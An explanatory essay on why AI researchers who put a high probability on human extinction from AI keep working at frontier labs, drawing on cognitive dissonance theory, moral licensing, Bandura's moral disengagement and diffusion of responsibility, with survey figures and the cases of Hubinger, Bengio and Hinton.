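# Cognitive dissonance and diffusion of responsibility among researchers building risky AI

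## Why people who fear AI work on it, and the terms for discussing it

Many of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone, yet they go on building it. Cognitive dissonance and diffusion of responsibility, two ideas from social psychology about how people live with conduct that conflicts with their beliefs, may help explain why.

Evan Hubinger is an example of a researcher who fears AI and works on it. He leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he thought Anthropic was trying its best but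 had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to find one. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the same danger. Hubinger stayed, and two weeks later Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, still described him as a current employee.

Taken literally, a 10% chance that everyone dies comes to about 800 million expected deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It adds that insiders can use a number like this as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Even if so, someone who does not know whether the technology they are helping to build will kill everyone still needs to justify working on it.

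### How common the belief is

Other employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have publicly voiced concerns like Hubinger's. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising very capable systems, backed him and added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Nanda and Ceron Uribe spoke in videos collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research and described in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

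Some risk estimates, often called p(doom), are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments do not regulate and the labs do not agree to slow down. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week.

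These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, Irving's has no time limit, and Williams's depends on what governments and companies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. People who make public statements about extinction are also not a random sample of AI researchers.

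Surveys help with that last problem. The best known is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to people who publish AI research, wherever they work. Its organisers asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared the 1,321 answers with those of AI models. The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. About one in twenty respondents gave 70% or more, while many others put the risk at or near zero.

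Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used four versions of the question and got similar answers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. This is a good answer to the worry that one unlucky phrase caused the result, but a weaker one to the critics, because all four versions asked respondents to give a number for an extreme outcome. People who have never thought about a question may be reluctant to write zero.

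A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries without mentioning extinction, asking them an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Extinction did not preoccupy most of them, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), describes a public debate that a few powerful voices dominate, with extreme promises and threats getting most of the attention. Of those polled, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two about equal and only 9% thought the risks greater. These results may be out of date, because the field changes quickly and the fieldwork was done in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) noted that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work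 through a problem in steps before they answer.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry more about misinformation from day to day, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. The London results do rule out the idea that the whole field is preoccupied with extinction.

Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. They could hold that view because of jobs, cyberattacks or concentrated power, so it does not show how likely they think doom is. It is still part of the same puzzle, especially if some of those who want frontier development to slow are working on it. Such people certainly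 exist, since 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to control the pace of development.

One possible explanation is that the professed fear is marketing, in which case there is no contradiction to explain. Axios reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. It is hard to rule this out for every executive. But Hubinger said publicly, weeks before a stock-market listing, that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build, which would be poor marketing. The employees in the Palisade videos insisted that they were sincere, though people doing marketing would say the same. The rest of the discussion takes most of these people at their word.

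### What the researchers actually do

A frontier lab first trains a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. After testing the model, the lab sells access to it. Revenue and investment pay for the next, stronger model.

Capabilities work makes models more powerful. Coxon had spent three years on it, doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts. Safety work, which is Hubinger's job, tries to make models controllable or harmless. The distinction matters because a safety researcher who fears AI can readily explain that his work makes it less dangerous, while a pretraining researcher has to give a longer explanation.

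The line is blurry in practice. Training a model to do what its users ask makes it safer in one respect and also much easier to sell. A safety team may also reassure customers and recruits, and so help a lab grow faster.

Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs an even better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that AI companies are now starting to pursue it while many of the people involved voice concern.

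### The terms

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger theorised that people are motivated to reduce it. Suppose a man thinks flying is wrecking the climate but books a flight to Thailand for a holiday. He can cancel the trip, decide that one seat makes no difference, or stop reading about the climate. Each of these is an example of dissonance reduction, which is a change of behaviour, belief or emphasis that lessens the discomfort.

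Moral licensing is the tendency, if it exists, to feel freer to act badly after doing something good. For example, a woman volunteers at a food bank on Saturday morning, is rude to a waiter that evening, and feels she has earned a little slack.

Albert Bandura, another psychologist, used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-blame while keeping their moral standards. For example, someone who pads an insurance claim might tell himself that the insurer overcharges everybody. He still believes fraud is wrong, and he would be disgusted to learn that his neighbour had done the same.

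Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible because others share the act or could step in. If six flatmates share a kitchen and the bin overflows, each may feel only slightly obliged to empty it. A related term, displacement of responsibility, means placing responsibility on a superior, a rival or the situation, as a ticket inspector does when he says that he doesn't make the rules.

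Compartmentalisation has two distinct meanings. Organisational compartmentalisation divides work and information so that each person sees only a part. In a bank, for example, one clerk checks a borrower's identity, a second values the house and a third approves the loan, and none of them knows that the family cannot afford it. Psychological compartmentalisation occurs when a person keeps two conflicting thoughts or roles separate, as when an animal lover enjoys bacon every morning without thinking about the pig, despite knowing where bacon comes from.

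### Four views of why they stay

Four explanations are in play, and each gives these ideas a different role.

- Beliefs change to fit the work: researchers who find it painful to build something they think deadly come to think it less deadly.
- Fears stay and the conscience goes quiet: researchers go on believing in the danger but find ways not to blame themselves for adding to it.
- No one feels responsible: large organisations split up the work and the decisions so finely that nobody experiences the outcome as their own doing.
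- Staying is a considered choice: researchers have weighed the danger and concluded that they do more good, or less harm, inside a lab than outside it.

If these are to be more than labels, they have to lead to different expectations about actual people.

| View | The researcher believes | The researcher feels | The researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs change to fit the work | The risk is small, distant or solvable, and seems smaller the longer one stays | Little conflict, and some irritation when others reopen the question | Keeps working and avoids or disputes alarming evidence |
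| Fears stay and the conscience goes quiet | The risk is high | Fear of the outcome, with little guilt about contributing to it | Warns others, keeps working and has a justification ready |
| No one feels responsible | The risk may be high, but one person's part changes nothing | Vague unease | Does the assigned task and leaves the larger question to others |
| Staying is a considered choice | The risk is high, and working inside is the better option | Fear, and ownership of the decision | Can name what would justify leaving, and leaves if it happens |

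Hubinger's post seems to count against the simplest version of the first row. He works at the centre of the thing he fears, and his estimate of the danger is still uncomfortably high. Marks's remark about seniority seems to count against it too. Senior people have the most invested in the work, so they should worry least if investment made people less worried. But this is one insider's impression, and the pattern could have other causes. Senior staff may see more of the unreleased models, or the most frightened people may have joined first. A defender of the view can also say that a different belief changed. Perhaps people come to think better of their own lab, so they believe both that "AI could kill everyone" and that "we are the careful ones". Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best would fit that, but the remark may also be true.

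The third row concerns how labs work as well as how people think. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that before she left in 2024, the organisation was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. People in such an organisation might each feel less responsible for the outcome. But diffusion of responsibility cannot fully explain the behaviour of someone who leads a team and states the danger in public.

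Rationalisation and considered choice are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because in both cases a worried person stays and has reasons. In a considered choice, the reasons led to the decision. In rationalisation they did not, though they may sound just as convincing. One test is to see what happens when a reason no longer holds. A researcher who says she stays because her lab is more careful than its rivals ought to reconsider if it stops being more careful. If she immediately finds a new reason and her conclusion never changes, it is fair to suspect rationalisation.

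Competition deserves particular scrutiny as a reason for building risky AI because it can be both a sound argument and a way of displacing responsibility. Irving accuses AI companies of overstating the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem. He told Reuters that companies "doing a very dangerous thing" should "just slow down". If he is right, "our rivals would only carry on without us" is a weaker reason than many lab employees think, though this would not mean they are insincere.

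Each of the four views can also be true of someone, since a lab has thousands of employees. More than one can fit the same person over time. Someone may join after careful thought, stop thinking about the question in their second year, and leave it to management in their third.

### Explaining conduct and judging it

None of this shows whether anyone is acting wrongly. A researcher whose optimism comes from dissonance reduction has a bad reason for it, but could still be right about the risk. Someone who has deliberated for years could also be making a terrible mistake. Finding out requires looking at AI itself and at how the researcher's work affects the danger, and psychology is little help with either.

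Explaining why people do something does not excuse it. Even if people in large organisations feel less responsible for what they jointly produce, they are not necessarily less responsible.

This kind of psychology also applies to people one agrees with. Somebody who leaves a highly paid job at a lab, for example, has a motive to believe that the danger was great enough to justify leaving.

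## The view that researchers change their beliefs to fit their work

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance gives the best reason to expect that people who build dangerous AI will come to think it less dangerous. The theory also specifies when beliefs should change and when they shouldn't. It implies, roughly, that a large salary makes this change less likely, whereas many outsiders suspect that people with large salaries to protect are more prone to it.

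### Festinger's theory

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Two related cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, when the two are considered alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. Whether one cognition "follows" from another depends more on what people expect than on logic. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) illustrates dissonance with the example of someone who stands unprotected in the rain and finds that he isn't getting wet.

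A pretraining researcher might put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%. She knows that she believes this and that her work makes AI more powerful. Someone who knew only about her belief would expect her to have a different job.

How much this bothers her depends on how important the conflicting thoughts are to her, and on how much else in her mind supports what she is doing. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the total discomfort as depending on a ratio:

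D / (D + C)

D is the combined weight of the thoughts that conflict with her behaviour, and C is the combined weight of those that support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thought of helping to kill everyone weighs 8 and her enjoyment of the work weighs 2. The ratio D/(D + C) is then 8/10, or 0.8. Adding a salary that weighs 6 lowers it to 8/16, or 0.5. She could get the same relief without the salary by coming to see the danger as less serious. If the thought of it weighed 2 instead of 8, the ratio would be 2/4, which is also 0.5.

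Festinger compared dissonance to hunger because both push people to relieve them. But he thought relief from dissonance was much harder to find than food, so people may live with a lot of dissonance for a long time. To reduce it, they can change the belief or the behaviour, add thoughts that support what they are doing, or treat the matter as trivial. They can also deny responsibility, for example by insisting that they never had a real choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, mention trivialisation and denial of responsibility as alternatives that later experimenters investigated.

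The prediction that the researcher will lower her risk estimate needs a further premise, Festinger's claim that people change whatever resists change least. Behaviour is hard to change when stopping would be painful or involve a loss, or when the person otherwise likes what she is doing, and all of this can be true of a job at a frontier lab. Beliefs about the world are hard to change when the facts are plain, as with the location of a building she walks past every morning. The facts about the chance of human extinction from AI are much less plain. Such an event has never happened, and researchers' estimates run from about zero to 70% and more. She can therefore move from 10% to 1% without saying anything that would embarrass her in front of other experts.

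Colleagues make it easier for a researcher's beliefs to shift to fit her work. Festinger thought that people find it very easy to reduce dissonance when those around them have the same dissonance, because they can reassure each other. He also described a factory worker who becomes a foreman. The new foreman does things he used to resent, so he adopts the opinions of other foremen and sees less of his old workmates. Festinger thought he actively seeks the other foremen's influence. A graduate student worried about AI risk would be much like him if she joined a lab, made friends there and lost touch with the worried people she knew before.

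The theory also predicts when beliefs will change. Festinger described an experiment in which Jon Jecker, a psychologist at Stanford, asked high-school girls to choose between two records they had rated as moderately attractive. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher and the other one lower. Ratings did not change systematically among girls who received both records or were still waiting to hear whether they would get one or both. So a researcher's beliefs should shift after she has taken the job and the matter feels settled, but hardly at all while she is weighing the offer. If she continues to treat her employment as an open question, she might keep her fears for longer.

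### The one-dollar lie

Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford for an experiment on "Measures of Performance". Each student spent an hour on two tasks that were meant to be dull. For the first half hour he put spools on a tray, emptied it and filled it again, and for the second he turned 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

The experimenter then told the student that the study was about expectations, and that an assistant normally told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were. He said the assistant couldn't come that day, and asked the student to fill in and to be on call in future. Some students got one dollar for this and others got twenty, a large sum for a few minutes' work. The next participant was a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters. She said a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the students assured her that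 it was very interesting. A control group did the tasks but told no lie.

Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked all of them what they had thought of the tasks. The interview appeared to be part of a separate survey by the psychology department, so the students had little reason to keep up the lie. They gave ratings from -5 to +5, and these were the averages:

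| Question | No lie | Lied for $1 | Lied for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | -0.45 | +1.35 | -0.05 |
| Would you take part in a similar experiment? | -0.62 | +1.20 | -0.25 |

The one-dollar group's enjoyment ratings differed from those of both other groups by more than chance would easily explain. The gaps in willingness to take part again were just as large, but the answers varied more and the statistical evidence was weaker.

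Festinger and Carlsmith explained the result by insufficient justification. A student paid twenty dollars had a clear reason to lie and could go on thinking the peg task was tedious. One dollar was too little to justify the lie, so a student paid that amount could relieve his discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable and that he had hardly lied.

A rival explanation is that the one-dollar students tried harder to be convincing and so persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student had been paid scored them for content and persuasiveness. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure, which counts against this explanation.

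The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after exclusions. Seven of the eleven excluded students came from the one-dollar group, and two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to call it fun. It was reasonable to exclude these two because they had not told the lie, but they had also got out of the conflict by changing their behaviour, so the final averages describe only students who went ahead with the lie. More seriously, Vaidis and colleagues did not find the expected effect when 39 laboratories repeated a later version of this kind of experiment.

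Cooper and Goren describe a related effect, effort justification, in *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*: "we come to like what we have suffered to attain". Unlike insufficient justification, which depends on having too little outside reason for an act, effort justification depends on how much a person has already endured for it. If a researcher spent six years on a doctorate and then a winter of sleepless nights rescuing a failing training run, deciding that the model should not exist would mean deciding that she had suffered for something bad.

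### What each way out would look like

The pretraining researcher could deal with her 10% in any of the ways Festinger and his successors described, and these ways would look quite different to an observer.

If she changes the belief, her estimate of the risk falls. A year after joining, she puts it at 2% and explains that she used to spend too much time reading alarming people online. She notices every silly mistake the model makes. She looks for errors in essays that warn of the danger but not in those that dismiss it. She may well be right about the risk, but the timing would suggest dissonance reduction, especially if friends who took jobs elsewhere read the same research and still put the risk at 10%.

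If she changes her behaviour, she can keep her estimate. She might resign, as Jacob Coxon did, or move to a safety team. Moving is a smaller change, and it removes less dissonance if she suspects that safety teams mostly help the company ship the next model.

Adding supporting thoughts is much easier. She still thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, but she tells her friends that AI will cure diseases and that a careful lab ought to be at the frontier. She also mentors young safety researchers at weekends. Some of these thoughts may be sound, but Festinger's ratio counts true reasons and comforting inventions alike as additions to C.

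Trivialising is harder to spot because the researcher never disputes the number. She jokes about it at lunch, says that any such figure is made up, pays into her pension, and treats 10% as a fact with no bearing on her work.

Finally, she can deny responsibility by saying that someone else would take her job within a month, or that the company's leaders make these decisions. Albert Bandura later gave a much fuller account of such rationalizations.

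Of the ways to reduce dissonance, only lowering one's estimate of the risk fits the view that researchers stop believing in the danger. Dissonance theory therefore gives that view limited support, because a researcher can reduce her dissonance in another way and still tell journalists that AI could kill everyone. The view also requires that lowering the estimate be easier than the alternatives. That is plausible for a researcher whose friends all think she worries too much, but less plausible at Anthropic, where someone who puts the risk at 10% has many colleagues who agree and can easily justify her work by thinking "we are the careful ones."

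### What high pay should do

Dissonance theory implies that very high pay should leave researchers' fears about dangerous work intact, contrary to the cynical assumption that the more people earn from such work, the more they persuade themselves it is safe. Festinger imagined a stranger who offers you a million dollars to say publicly that you like reading comic books. You would say it, take the money and go on disliking comic books. Likewise, a researcher who earns a fortune can explain why she does the work without believing it is safe. A colleague who joined on a modest salary because he wanted to help humanity can't point to the money, so he should feel more pressure to believe that he is helping.

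Festinger reported a second experiment that supports this. Arthur Cohen of New York University had students write essays against their own opinions for 50 cents, $1, $5 or $10. The less they received, the more they came to agree with what they had written. Afterward, the students who got $10 held their original opinion more firmly than a control group that wrote no essay.

Threats work in a similar way. Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith forbade four-year-olds to play with a toy they liked and then left the room. None of the children touched it, but those threatened mildly tended to like the toy less afterwards, while those threatened severely tended to like it more. By analogy, an employee who would be ruined financially by speaking about the danger can stay silent and go on being afraid, but one who stays silent because speaking might make a meeting awkward has more reason to decide that there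 was nothing to say.

Some evidence from the labs fits the prediction, because well-paid people there have kept their fears. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race between the companies could end in disaster. Coxon described colleagues who accept the race as a fact and keep their heads down, even though they see a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

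But they are poor evidence for the theory, because nobody assigned their salaries at random. Festinger and Carlsmith raised the same problem with an earlier study by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who had found less change of opinion with larger rewards. Larger rewards had also persuaded more people to comply, so the groups differed from the start. A high salary may likewise attract worried people who would have turned down a low one, or Anthropic may hire people who are already afraid of AI. A better test would compare the same employees' risk estimates before and after a sudden change in their wealth, although a gain in company shares would also give them a larger stake in the company's success.

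The prediction also has weak points. Money reduces dissonance only if the person can accept it as a reason. Twenty dollars is a decent excuse for a white lie about a peg-turning task, but "I took a one-in-ten risk with everyone's life because the pay was excellent" is an awful thing to believe about oneself, and might add to the discomfort. High pay also makes resigning more costly. Even if it reduces a researcher's dissonance overall, she is less likely to resolve what remains by resigning, and so more likely to change her beliefs. Later experiments varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than the reward, on the theory that people who feel free can't blame outside pressure. A researcher with job offers from four companies is very free to refuse, so this theory suggests that she would feel more dissonance.

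Idealistic staff may not lower their risk estimates either. In the 1959 experiment, students paid one dollar to lie rated the study as more scientifically important than students paid twenty dollars did. The difference was statistically weak, but Festinger and Carlsmith had thought it might appear, because a lie is easier to justify if it serves important science. An idealist at a lab could likewise keep believing the 10% risk estimate and come to think that the company's mission matters even more than he had supposed.

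### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio is one of the few AI researchers who have written about their own experience of this. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he described how he had understood the case for catastrophic risk for years without acting on it.

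In 2019 Bengio read *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that humanity could lose control of machines more capable than itself. He followed the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off, the systems in his lab were far less capable than people, and he expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. He was glad that other people studied safety while he worked on medicine, climate change and discrimination, and helped to produce a declaration on responsible AI.

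Bengio's account includes almost every way out that dissonance theorists describe: the danger is remote, the work does good, and someone else is looking after the problem. He also couldn't justify his work by pointing to a fortune. According to TIME, the higher salaries in industry never enticed him, though Fortune (2023) notes that he once advised Microsoft. In his talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), he says he stayed in academia when many colleagues left for companies because he wanted AI to be developed to do good. He is close to the kind of idealist whose beliefs, according to the theory, should change most.

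When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed anyway, because the system had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap between such systems and deliberate human thought. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for a pause.

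His explanation of why this was hard is close to Festinger's but has more to do with self-respect. Accepting the danger meant questioning his role and the value of his work since 1986. He wrote that most people want to think they are good and are contributing something worthwhile, and that it is painful to find they may have been contributing to something very destructive. He thought human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. On some days he wished he could still do so, but he kept thinking of his 20-month-old grandchild. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

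The obvious alternative explanation is that Bengio learned something new. In 2019 the best AI systems were weak, and most of his field thought the danger was distant. By the spring of 2023 the systems were much stronger, and he changed his mind. Hinton did so at about the same time, and Bengio told TIME that they reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". Both men had as much invested in deep learning as anyone, so if investment kept people from seeing the danger, they should have been among the last to see it. Bengio's beliefs also moved in the painful direction, which counts against a strong form of the dissonance view. By contrast, *When Prophecy Fails*, a disputed study that Festinger wrote with two colleagues, described believers whose faith grew stronger after events had proved them wrong.

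New evidence explains well when Bengio changed his mind, but it does not fully explain why he ignored the danger for years before that. ChatGPT showed him that powerful AI might come soon, but he already understood Russell's argument, and a danger to all of humanity is worth some attention even if it is fifty years away. By his own account, it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be available to everyone. That sounds more like he avoided the question than considered and answered it. So dissonance may have delayed a change that the evidence eventually forced. Festinger allowed for this, since he thought people find it harder to distort their beliefs as the facts become plainer. But Bengio's case gives the theory only modest support, because the theory can explain both why he ignored the danger and why he stopped ignoring it.

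Bengio criticised his earlier self more harshly in an October 2026 open letter to employees of frontier labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments and fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He had told himself that others would fix any problem in time. He wrote that the "cognitive dissonance became too much" when ChatGPT came out.

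This confession supports the dissonance view about as directly as any could, but it came nearly four years after the event, in a letter meant to persuade people to leave their jobs. Bengio had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and he told his readers that it lacked people like them. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany at 300 million Canadian dollars. Someone who has rebuilt his career around a danger has his own motive to see his former doubts about it as self-deception. Bengio more or less conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that biases probably still affected his thinking and urged people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

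Memory is a problem too, even over a few months. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and in his essay he denied ever saying this. Fortune quoted him from the same interview as saying "You could say I feel lost." He may have objected only to the part about his life's work. But if there can be doubt about what he said in a recorded interview that year, notes or risk estimates from 2019 would be stronger evidence of why he believed something in 2019 than his recollection is.

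## The view that researchers keep their fears and quiet their consciences

Yoshua Bengio spent years not thinking about the danger of AI, but many people at frontier labs, such as Evan Hubinger, now talk about it openly and keep working there. One explanation is that they still fear the outcome but no longer blame themselves for their part in it.

A pretraining researcher might put the risk at 10% when she starts the job and still put it at 10% two years later. She still warns her parents about it, but she no longer lies awake thinking about her own contribution. A survey that measured only her risk estimate would show no change. To detect the change, researchers would also need to ask how much she would blame herself if the worst happened.

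*Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) explains how this could happen. Bandura thought that moral conduct depends more on how people react to themselves than on abstract reasoning. In his view, people avoid doing wrong because they would think badly of themselves afterwards. But something has to set off these reactions, and people have many ways of preventing that. So the researcher can believe that endangering people is wrong, and that her work endangers everyone, and still feel fine about herself.

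This view overlaps with dissonance theory, since Festinger's successors also counted denying responsibility as a way to reduce discomfort. The two differ over whether the researcher lowers her estimate of the risk. If she has already stopped blaming herself, she has much less reason to lower it.

### Moral licensing

A good deed might quiet a conscience in two ways. It can earn moral credits, which offset later bad deeds, or provide moral credentials, which change how a later act looks. A food-bank volunteer who is rude to a waiter is using moral credits if she thinks "that was rude, but I've earned some slack". If she instead thinks "I'm a kind person, so I was only being direct", she is relying on credentials and doesn't believe she was rude.

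The original experiments, in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), were about credentials. More than half of 202 Princeton students judged five statements about women as right or wrong. Some read crude claims about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others read the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject. All 202 then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders, and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better. Men who had read the crude version, and rejected more of it, leaned further towards a man than the other men did. Women's answers hardly differed, perhaps because the statements had insulted them. The effect did not appear among 39 other men who only rated how ambiguous the claims were, so reading the claims was not enough to produce it.

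In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. One was plainly the best, and the experimenters varied whether that applicant was a white man, a white woman or a black man. The students then answered either the cement question or one about whether a black or a white recruit would better suit a police force whose officers told racist jokes. Students whose best applicant had been a woman or a black man favoured a man or a white recruit more strongly than those whose best applicant had been a white man.

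The third experiment, with 30 students, tested whether people were only protecting their reputations. A second experimenter gave some of the students the police question, so they thought whoever read their answer would not know whom they had picked before. This made almost no difference to their answers, so credentials seemed to reassure people about themselves as well as improve how they looked to others.

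| Experiment | With credentials | Without credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting sexist statements (men only) | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Choosing a woman or a black applicant | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Same, one experimenter | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Same, two experimenters | 4.8 | 4.2 |

These are average answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 strongly favours a man or a white candidate. The differences are modest, the hiring decisions were hypothetical, and the one replication in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies found no consistent effect. Any conclusion about AI researchers based on these results therefore depends on the effect being real.

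If the effect is real, working at a frontier lab offers many ways to earn moral credentials. An executive who funds a large safety team may see the company's next model as the product of a careful firm, though he would have called the same model reckless if a rival had built it. A researcher who has published a paper on catching deceptive models may feel that she is also being safety-minded when she works on making models more capable. Public warnings could have this effect too, because someone who has told a newspaper that AI might kill everyone will find it hard to see himself as complacent.

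A pledge to give away one's wealth looks more like a credit. A researcher may feel that donating money for malaria nets makes up for some of the danger from AI, though it does nothing to reduce that danger. The pledge could also be a credential, since she can tell herself that she is obviously not building AI to get rich.

Monin and Miller stressed that credentials make people more comfortable acting on a wish they already have, but do not strengthen the wish. Licensing therefore can't explain why anyone wants to build powerful AI. The students' good deeds had also required no sacrifice, since they had only picked the best applicant. Monin and Miller compared this to treating "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as a mountain of virtue. A researcher could likewise take comfort from writing a safety paper that makes no one safer.

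Safety work licenses capabilities work if a researcher would have been less willing to do the capabilities work without it. Doing both is not evidence of licensing, because the two overlap, managers assign both, and the researcher might have done the capabilities work anyway. To test for licensing, a lab could ask a random half of its researchers to describe their contributions to safety and the other half to describe their commutes, and then invite everyone to join a project that many of them consider risky. More volunteers from the first group would be evidence of licensing. If the first group also found the project less objectionable than the second did, that would point to credentials, whereas if they found it just as objectionable and joined anyway, that would point to credits.

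The order of events is a poor substitute for such a test. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they were not racist. Similarly, if a company announces a safety fund a week before it releases a model, the planned release may have prompted the fund. If a researcher ships a model and then gives money to a safety charity, the donation looks more like a sign of guilt, which researchers with quiet consciences are not supposed to feel.

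Credentials may also persuade some audiences more than others. Krumm (2006) found that they worked better on observers from the majority group than on members of stigmatised groups. That setting is very different from AI research, but safety publications might similarly reassure other engineers more than they reassure people who think those engineers are putting them in danger.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

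Moral disengagement needs no good deed. Bandura listed eight ways to avoid self-blame, and someone padding an insurance claim could use any of them.

| Mechanism | What the person tells himself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "The money is for my daughter's education." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I rounded it up." |
| Advantageous comparison | "It's nothing next to what bankers get away with." |
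| Displacement of responsibility | "The broker told me to write that." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "The whole street did it after the flood." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | "They won't even notice." |
| Dehumanisation | "They're just suits." |
| Blaming the victim | "They asked for it by overcharging me." |

Displacement of responsibility fits AI developers' public statements best. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, said he regretted his life's work. As Fortune (2023) reported, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was putting the responsibility on the situation, since the technology would arrive with or without him. But he called it an excuse, which suggests he knew it didn't really justify his work. He had also just left Google, so he wasn't using it to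 justify staying.

The excuse that somebody else would have done the work is weaker for Hinton than it would be for an ordinary lab employee today. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalled that almost everybody in computer science used to think neural networks were nonsense. Because so few people believed in them, somebody else might have taken decades longer to do what he did.

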